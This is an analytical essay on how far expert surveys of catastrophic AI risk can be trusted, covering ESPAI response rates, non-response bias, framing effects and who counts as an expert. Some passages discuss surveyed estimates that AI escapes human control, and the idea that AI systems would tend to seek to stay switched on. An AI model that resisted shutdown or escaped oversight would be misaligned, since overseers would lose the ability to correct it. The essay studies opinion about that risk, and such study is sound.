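# The validity of expert surveys on catastrophic risk

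## What do these surveys ask, and what would make an answer valid?

In an expert survey on catastrophic risk, specialists estimate how likely it is that some technology or event will kill a great many people or end humanity. Most of these surveys have gone to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of past catastrophes from advanced AI, so people who want a number tend to ask those who know the technology. Journalists and policymakers then quote the answers.

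Probably the best-known answer comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), part of a series that the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2,778 researchers who took part gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI, with human extinction as the example. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, nearly all the headlines about the survey in early January 2024 were that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

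That headline contains three claims. The first is about what 2,778 people wrote in a form, the second is about what AI researchers in general believe, including the large majority who never filled in the form, and the third is about how likely the catastrophe is. The first claim requires an accurate count and a question that the respondents understood. The second also requires that the respondents resemble the people who didn't respond, and that answers stay stable when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. The third also requires some reason to think that these people forecast well. An answer is therefore valid only for a particular claim, so the 5% could record opinion accurately and still be a poor estimate of the danger.

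### What the respondents wrote

AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% is therefore conditional on the machines existing. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone ever builds them, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if so, should put the chance of both at only 4%. The question also sets no deadline, and extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. The headlines left out these details, which may not matter much in practice, since AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in three versions,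 and got medians of 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues suggest that most people who filled in the bottom category had something of that kind in mind.

A probability in such a survey is a degree of belief. A respondent who answers 5% thinks the outcome is about as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 5 of the 100 balls are red. The number does not measure a frequency, and two well-informed people can give different answers without either making an arithmetical mistake.

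The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. For the answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, because the one very high answer raises the mean but not the median. In the 2023 data, the median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent's five numbers had to add up to 100%, but the five medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to 75%, so no respondent could have entered this "median view" of AI's impact. The median also hides the spread of answers, since 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

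### From the respondents to the field

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 92% of them, 20,066 in all. The organisers first drew two random groups of 1,003 authors and offered payment to only one. Payment raised participation, so they then offered $50 to everyone. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, less than three weeks after it began. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

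The organisers assigned questions, and versions of questions, to respondents at random, which kept the form short and let them test whether wording mattered. Nearly everyone, 2,704 people, answered the question about long-run impact, whereas the three direct questions about extinction have 1,321, 661 and 655 answers because fewer people were shown them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, but some readers mistook the smaller numbers for a sign that people had refused to answer.

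The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on who counts as invited and who counts as having answered. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed. The 2,778 people who answered at least one question are 15% of the 18,459 who could have received the email. Counting only the 2,650 who reached the end, as a share of all the addresses, gives 13%.

A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate if the people who answer have similar views to those who don't. If their views differ, the survey suffers from non-response bias. Suppose half of a field of 1,000 people would say 10% and the other half 1%, for a mean of 5.5%. If 100 of the worried half reply but only 50 of the calm half do, the mean of the replies is 7%. It is unclear which direction such a bias would take. Critics of the ESPAI suspect that worried researchers answer more readily, while *Artificial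 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Some conclusions hold however large the non-response bias is. Roughly a thousand respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. AI Impacts sees this as one use for the data. The field's median, however, depends on what the non-respondents think. The median of everyone invited would be 0% if all the non-respondents would have answered 0%, and 50% if they would all have answered 50%. Generalizing from respondents to the field therefore depends entirely on evidence about the people who did not answer, and AI Impacts has gathered some by comparing the two groups.

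Self-selection can greatly skew a survey's results, as a Harvard audience illustrates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had come to hear about the subject, using a question adapted from the ESPAI's general question on extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and their mean was 50.5%. AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, their question had an extra parenthesis, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Still, the Harvard figure shouldn't be reported as the opinion of Harvard, let alone of AI researchers, and the same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to any survey that people can decline.

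Even a survey with a perfect sample can mislead if the answers depend on the phrasing. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should make no difference. When AI Impacts asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, the combined answer was 17 years. When it gave respondents specific years and asked for the probability by each, the answers implied 34 years. When an effect is that large, the result partly reflects how the question was asked, and it is doubtful that the field has one definite belief for a survey to measure.

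### From the field's belief to the risk

Even if every author had replied and changes in wording had not affected the answers, the 5% would be the opinion of the field, and the field could still be wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that specialists in many subjects have forecast poorly.

Forecasting researchers check probability forecasts in two main ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should happen; if 60 happen, her "10%" has meant 30%. The second is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0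 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For events that happen 5% of the time, always saying 5% gives an average score of 0.0475, compared with 0.07 for always saying 20% and about 0.049 for always saying 1%.

Neither check works for forecasts of human extinction. Measuring calibration requires many events, and extinction can happen only once. If it never happens, someone who said 5% gets a score of 0.0025 and someone who said 0.1% gets 0.000001, a difference far too small to distinguish skill from luck on a single question. If it does happen, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Evidence about accuracy therefore has to come mainly from how the same people, or people like them, have done on questions whose answers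 are now known.

### Four ways of asking

The ESPAI is a mass survey of authors. Its great advantage is that the organisers know whom they invited, so they can calculate a response rate and study the people who declined. However, the answers are shallow because a respondent spends about a quarter of an hour on the whole form. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent survey of this type and the largest, drawing on more than 4,000 AI researchers.

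Small surveys of specialists go to people who have already spent much time on the risk. Rob Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. That 38% response rate is well above the ESPAI's, but most of the people surveyed presumably chose their work because they think the danger is real, so a higher response rate doesn't make them representative of AI researchers. A commenter on the post, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced notably lower estimates on somewhat similar questions.

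In a Delphi panel, a method that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the organisers collect estimates, show the group everyone's answers and reasons without names, and ask again, usually over several rounds. This feedback can clear up misunderstandings and bring out facts that only one member knew. It can also draw people towards the middle just because they can see where the middle is, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy.

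Forecasting tournaments also grade participants' forecasts on many questions, including some that resolve within a few years. The main example in this field is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophes and argue about them. Superforecasters are people chosen for their high measured accuracy in earlier tournaments. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts each account for roughly half of the total variation, so about half of the uncertainty would remain even if one knew which expert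 to trust.

### From 2008 to 2026

The earliest surveys were small. Participants in a conference on global catastrophic risk answered one in 2008, and others followed in 2009 and 2011. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a brief questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, which asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and what risks it would bring. The ESPAI surveyed authors from two venues in 2016, ran again in 2022, and expanded to six venues in 2023. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

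Grace and colleagues summarise related work by other groups: a 2019 survey of machine-learning authors by Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, and the XPT. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* also surveyed national security professionals.

| Survey | Who answered | Catastrophe in question | Result |
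|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 machine-learning authors took part | Extremely bad long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | Median 2% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 559 machine-learning authors | Same | Median 5% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 computational linguists took part | AI decisions cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed that this is plausible |
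| XPT, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,704 AI authors | Extremely bad long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | Median 5% |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | National security professionals | AI causes at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance |

The results in the last column can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The events range from ten million deaths to human extinction, the deadlines range from 2050 to no deadline, and some results are medians while others are shares of respondents.

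Several recent surveys do not ask for a probability of catastrophe, or lead with something else. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that when O'Donovan's team asked researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with the ESPAI's 5%, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about current misuse. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but one cannot infer a probability of catastrophe from that policy preference.

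AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI round in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as coming soon. They were still missing in late March 2026, when the creator of a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them. They do not seem to have appeared since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used a question from the 2023 round, word for word, as its standard question for language models in November 2026. The latest ESPAI figures available are therefore three years old and record what AI researchers thought in the autumn of 2023.

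## Who counts as an expert, and how much does the estimate depend on it?

AI Impacts treats people as experts if they published at one of six AI venues in a given year. Other organisers have surveyed people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe, or officials who might have to respond to one, and have obtained very different estimates. The estimates differ partly because of who was surveyed and partly because of the questions they were asked.

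### What each group is expert in

To estimate the probability that people lose control of AI and a catastrophe follows, a person has to judge whether anyone will build systems powerful enough, whether people would lose control of them, and whether that would kill a great many people before anyone could stop it. If she gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 30% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, her estimate is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 4.8%. Raising only the last probability to 60% triples the estimate.

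Machine-learning researchers presumably know most about the first step. Safety researchers study the second, and national security officials have experience with the third because they have seen how governments cope with emergencies. Nobody's job covers all three, so every respondent has to guess at part of the answer.

In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 63% of the AI experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, basic to AI safety, that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but according to the results section that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) The safety researchers, however, knew slightly less than the other respondents about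 standard machine-learning concepts.

### The surveys side by side

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, asked attendees how likely humanity is to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody answered below 5%. The question did not mention AI, so the figure covers every cause. Respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

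The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. A commenter on the results argued that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with one school of thought, which the commenter guessed represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. One organiser agreed that they had selected the group this way and considered that fair for an event about existential risk.

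In 2021, Bensinger sent a survey to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and three other organisations, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 respondents gave medians of 20% and 30%. Neither question was limited to outcomes in which people die. Respondents could even count a future far better than the present if it fell far enough short of what was possible, although one wrote that the wording left this unclear.

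The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Nearly half had worked in the Department of Defense and about a third in the Department of State, according to the institute's summary. Almost all (93%) had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. They gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

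The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. A median does not show how many respondents expected the event. If "expected" means a probability above 50%, the share could be well above or below a third.

| Population | Sample | Event | Horizon | Result |
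|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| People working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger, 2021) | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse than it could have been, through too little technical safety research | None | Median 20%, mean about 30% |
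| Same | Same | Same loss, because AI systems do not do what their deployers wanted | None | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
| National security practitioners (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) | 111 | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33% |
| Same | Same | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | By 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance |
| Academic, industry and safety researchers (Field, 2025) | 111 of about 1,090 | No event; respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated" | None | 43% agreed |

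The table does not rank these groups by how worried they are. The national security practitioners had the highest median, but it was for a loss of control, which need not kill anyone. When they considered a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths, only 40% gave it a 5% chance or more, so their median was below 5%. They therefore seem more pessimistic than the safety leaders on the first result but far less pessimistic on the second. The second comparison is probably closer to the truth, because even the least worried safety leader gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or disempowerment, and extinction would involve far more than 10 million deaths. However, the safety leaders were considering a period fifty years longer and causes other than AI.

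Comparing Bensinger's 2021 survey with another from the same year gives a better idea of how much it matters who is surveyed, because both reached people who work on long-term AI risk. In the other survey, 75 researchers estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. These estimates were much lower than Bensinger's, although the question included catastrophes from deliberate misuse of AI, which should if anything have raised them. One likely reason is that researchers from MIRI, whose staff are unusually pessimistic, made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and only 1 of 43 in the other. On Bensinger's second question, MIRI researchers gave a mean of 80%, compared with about 21% among respondents from OpenAI. Without MIRI and the people who named no employer, the overall mean on that question falls from about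 40% to 28%. The other survey also offered a list of answers with many more low probabilities than high ones, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

In 2017 Bensinger, who worked in the field at MIRI, predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to the first question in his survey. When he asked, 11 of 19 (58%) did. People inside a small field may be poor guides to what their colleagues believe, and a journalist who asks one or two of them will get a worse estimate of those beliefs than even a flawed survey would give.

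### Why no field's average is neutral

People choose what to work on partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 graduates have the same training, but half put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other, more worried half put it at 20%, for an average of 11%. If safety research attracts 100 of the worried graduates and 10 of the others, the average among safety researchers is about 18%. If companies that build AI hire 100 of the worried graduates and 300 of the others, the average among builders is 6.5%. The gap between the two professions comes entirely from who joined them, since nobody has learned anything new since graduating.

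Some people become worried only after years of safety research, and others lose their worries by building the systems. But people may also choose a profession partly because of views they already hold. A gap between two professions is therefore weak evidence about the risk, because much of it might have existed before anyone started work. Surveying all graduates, whatever their profession, would remove this problem, but most of them would know little about the subject. In general, the more knowledge an organiser requires, the more the sample will consist of people who had a reason to acquire it.

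Superforecasters avoid part of this problem because they weren't chosen for an interest in AI. Their median XPT estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was far below the AI experts'. It is a separate question whether their forecasting record makes them better judges of this risk.

A larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. Non-response bias would be just as large among 11,000 respondents as among 111. In the foreword to the national security survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's chief executive and his co-author nonetheless present the sample size as protection against bias in either direction.

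People can also drop out because they reject the premise of a question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take the ESPAI after reading it, partly because some questions assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The survey's average therefore excludes his view, although he is an expert by any ordinary standard.

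The division between worried safety researchers and unworried builders is also less clear than the example suggests, because many safety researchers work at the companies that build AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond human understanding or control. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so concern is not confined to safety teams. But the statement is a petition, and it does not report how many employees saw it and did not sign. It also asks the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, which a person could favour while thinking the chance of catastrophe quite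 small.

Field's survey allows a rough comparison of the groups, using ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is very large for a five-point scale, but the gap between academics and people in industry is small enough to be due to chance.

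These averages come from very small groups. Field reports 111 respondents, but the published shares for each occupation fit a total of 86, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. All nine of the safety researchers' average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme through which Field ran the survey, so it is doubtful that they represent safety researchers in general, although the gap is in the direction one would expect from people who chose that work.

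### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Safety researchers may be more worried than other AI researchers either because of selection or because they know the arguments. If they are more worried because they know the arguments, other AI researchers should perhaps defer to them. Field leans towards this explanation, suggesting that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

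Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

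The safety researchers could account for even this weak link. Suppose that seven of the 86 respondents were safety researchers, and that they rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than the rest, as Field's averages imply. Suppose also that their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above everyone else's, a plausible guess for people who study the subject. These seven alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 79. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this happened.

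Causation could also run the other way, since a researcher who starts to worry about AI will probably read about it and pick up the vocabulary. People rarely come across some of Field's terms unless they go looking for safety writing. One example is "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. People who know the terminology of astrology are presumably also more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

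Field's survey also included a small experiment. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about advanced technology, one of them an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. If people were unconcerned only because they had never encountered the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field could not show that the readings had a significant effect, and people responded similarly to very different texts.

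This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation. Reading for less than five minutes is no substitute for knowing a literature, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. An experiment of that size could detect only a large effect.

Field's survey also shows that many researchers take catastrophic risk seriously without having read much about it. While 63% of respondents barely knew instrumental convergence or had never heard of it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If both figures describe the same people, at least 40% of the sample must belong to both groups. Agreement doesn't imply a high estimate, since someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily agree that researchers should be concerned. On balance, the survey establishes a weak association between knowing the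 concepts and worrying about the risk, which gives little reason to prefer the estimates of people who know the concepts.

### Motives that could push estimates up or down

Respondents may also have reasons to misreport their estimates, or to believe a number that suits them. People who work on AI risk gain attention and funding if others think the risk is high, and a high estimate makes their work seem important. A commenter on Bensinger's survey who had done some AI-related work admitted to this last incentive. Bensinger warned that respondents knew he considered the risk high and might have adjusted their answers towards his.

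Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, links talk of runaway AI to the investment boom and notes that a study of accelerating progress at Anthropic appeared in the same month as the company's share sale. On this view, warning that AI may soon exceed human control also advertises how powerful it is. This may explain some public statements by executives, but it is less convincing for answers to an anonymous survey, which cannot raise the share price much. Salvaggio also does not measure how much the motive changes anyone's estimate.

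Sponsors have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the national security survey, has published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This is a reason to read the survey questions closely, but it is not evidence that the sponsor influenced the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff include two of the report's four authors.

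Other motives would push estimates down. In discussing his results, Bensinger suggested that one is concern for reputation, since people can sound like crackpots if they call a new danger likely, but like sober scientists if they call it unlikely but worth attention. He also thought that some people might keep high estimates to themselves for fear of causing a panic. He was talking about people who work on AI risk, so these pressures may lower public estimates even in the most worried group.

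Employees of AI companies could also have financial and career reasons to play down the danger. Common Dreams reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he claimed that many colleagues in the industry privately fear AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His claim is consistent with the idea that public statements understate private worry, but it is one person's account of what others think, and he made it while criticising his former employers.

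There is some evidence that people's opinions align with their employers' interests on other subjects. In a University College London survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought that companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics were closer to the public. The difference is modest, and it may arise because people who approve of the practice are more willing to work in the industry, not because employers changed their minds. The companies' interest is also obvious when the question is about data use, whereas Salvaggio and the critics of industry complacency disagree about which answer on catastrophic risk would serve the companies.

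If concern for reputation keeps estimates down, people should give higher ones anonymously than under their own names. The commenter who admitted to an incentive for high estimates also kept a database of published ones, and ranked Bensinger's anonymous results about fourth highest of roughly fifteen. That fits the theory, but the lower results of the three earlier anonymous surveys do not. Another commenter noticed that they had given unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years in two conversations with people who might find high numbers off-putting. This is the most direct evidence of the effect in the discussion of Bensinger's survey, and it comes from one person's memory. Measuring the effect properly would require putting the same question to similar people and deciding at random who answers by name.

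## Do the researchers who do not answer think differently?

AI Impacts emailed 20,066 authors in 2023, and roughly 17,300 of them did not answer any questions. Some addresses had stopped working, most people presumably ignored the message, and a few looked at the questions and declined. This biases the result only if the people who did not answer think differently from those who did. We cannot tell from the response rate whether they do.

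### From the response rate to the bias

Let r be the response rate, R the mean answer of the respondents, and N the mean answer that the non-respondents would have given. The mean for everyone invited is then rR + (1 − r)N. The bias is the error from using the respondents' mean in its place:

R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r)(R − N)

The bias is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the respondents' mean and the nonrespondents' mean. In the earlier example, half of a field of 1,000 people are worried and would say 10%, and half are calm and would say 1%. If 100 worried and 50 calm people reply, the respondents' mean is 7%. The 400 worried and 450 calm people who do not reply have a mean of about 5.24%. Multiplying the difference of 1.76 points by 0.85 gives a bias of 1.5 points, which is the gap between 7% and the field's true mean of 5.5%.

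A low response rate therefore permits a large bias but doesn't prove that there is one. At a 15% response rate, the bias is 85% of the difference between those who answer and those who don't, so there is no bias if the two groups don't differ. A higher rate doesn't guarantee a smaller bias either, because the difference between the groups can grow as the rate rises. If reminders bring in another 100 worried people and no calm ones, the response rate in the example rises from 15% to 25%, and the bias rises from 1.5 to 2.7 points.

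*Against All Odds*, a study of how well samples perform as response rates fall, says there is no bias if people's answers have zero covariance with their probability of responding. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. Nonresponse does no harm on average when people miss a survey because they are on holiday, but it does when they delete it because they find the subject silly. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists the importance of the topic to the person among the influences on participation, and adds that the decision may be partly emotional. Because the covariance depends on what a question is about, the same survey can be accurate on one question and badly biased on another.

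Survey researchers have looked for a link between response rates and bias in studies that could estimate the bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, analysed 59 such studies. According to *Against All Odds*, their work and an earlier analysis by Groves in 2006 found that the response rate was not a good indicator of average bias. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, agreed, but noted that the profession and the public had both learned to use response rates. A later analysis of 69 papers by Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018) found less bias where response rates were higher, so there may be a weak link.

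This research means that critics cannot dismiss the ESPAI's results just because 85% of people did not answer, but it also means that defenders cannot take reassurance from a normal response rate. AI Impacts points to an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The ESPAI's 15% is respectable by that standard, but the rate could have been the same even if every sceptic in the field had ignored the invitation.

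### What the answers prove without any assumptions

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the ESPAI's respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. If 15% of a population respond, and 45% of those (a round figure within that range) give a risk of at least 10%, then these respondents make up 0.15 × 0.45 = 6.75% of the population. The share in the whole population is also 6.75% if none of the non-respondents would give so high a number, and 6.75% + 85% = 91.75% if all of them would. Without an assumption about the non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 92%.

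The interval is 85 points wide because 85% of people did not respond, and inviting more people would not narrow it.

Nobody believes either extreme, and fairly mild assumptions narrow the range considerably. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give at least 10%, the share of the population doing so would be about 26%. If the share among non-respondents were within 20 points of the respondents' 45%, the population share would be between 28% and 62%. But someone could reject these assumptions without contradicting the data.

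Some survey results would take much stronger selection to overturn than others. In the 2023 data, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose the true share among all authors was only 50%, the lowest share that would keep the field's median at 5% or more. The respondents' 58% would then arise if 17% of the more worried half replied and 13% of the less worried half, a difference small enough that an organiser would have trouble noticing it. By contrast, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. For the true share to be only one author in ten, 57% of those worried authors would have had to reply, compared with 10% of everyone else. Mild selection could therefore have moved the headline median, though perhaps not very far, but only extreme selection could have produced these results if serious concern were rare in the field.

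### One survey, three response rates

Comparing surveys by response rate requires checking what their organisers counted. The National Academies credit much of the agreement on definitions to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which began publishing its *Standard Definitions* in the late 1990s. These standards still allow several rates for the same survey.

The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry. The team emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. Recipients started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the team analysed the 4,260 completed ones with a "yes" to the consent question. The response rate is 7.6% counting questionnaires started, 5.3% counting those completed and 4.3% counting those analysed. The published rate is 7.6%, although the findings come only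 from the questionnaires the team analysed.

| Stage | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Started or opened the form | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,704 (13.5%) on long-run impact |

AI Impacts compares the ESPAI's 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, which overstates the gap. The 15% includes unfinished forms and leaves out failed addresses, while the 4% counts only finished forms and includes failed addresses. Measured as finished forms out of all addresses, the ESPAI's rate is about 2.5 times as high, not 3.5 times. Payment may explain much of the remaining gap, since the London team offered none.

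Bias should be judged by the share of invited people whose answers went into a given result. This share can be lower than any rate the organisers publish. The London team's open-ended question about worries received 3,718 non-blank answers, or 3.7% of the people emailed.

### The ESPAI's own checks

AI Impacts has done more than most organisers to look for non-response bias. Its checks differ a great deal in what they can detect.

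The invitation was vague, so few people can have accepted or declined it because of the questions about extinction. Some could have guessed that the survey would include such questions. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the emails named several organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, although AI Impacts says the linked pages did not put extinction risk up front. People could also open the form, look around and leave, and 492 did so without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the form required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In the most unfavourable case, all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Adding them to the sample would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, which would put the median just under 5%.

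However, even a vague invitation can draw a biased sample, because researchers' interest in the future of AI may be related to their opinions about it. A researcher who considers long-range speculation about AI a waste of time has a reason to ignore an email on "the future of AI progress", whether or not it mentions risk, and may well also be someone who would answer 0%. More than 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the form, and the wording of the invitation is no evidence of what they think.

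Payment should weaken this kind of selection, because $50 for 15 minutes appeals to people with no interest in the subject. AI Impacts compared how many people answered in its first two random groups, one paid and one unpaid, but it has not published a comparison of their answers. That comparison would have been the survey's most direct test, since lower estimates from the paid group would have suggested that interest in the topic pushes the results up. But with 1,003 people in each group and perhaps 150 replies, only a big difference would have stood out from chance.

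In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, where the direct question about extinction appeared. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who left and another 5% who skipped the question were the least concerned of all. The true median would then be the observed 45th percentile, which is still an answer of 5%. This rules out the theory that enough sceptics quit on seeing questions about extinction to change the median. The same reasoning would not have ruled out that theory in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

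Grace further argues that since hardly anyone leaves on seeing the questions, it would be surprising if many people stayed away because they expected such questions. This argument is weaker, because respondents had already spent several minutes on the survey when they reached the questions about extinction, and presumably wanted their $50. They could have finished a survey that they would not have started if they had known what was in it.

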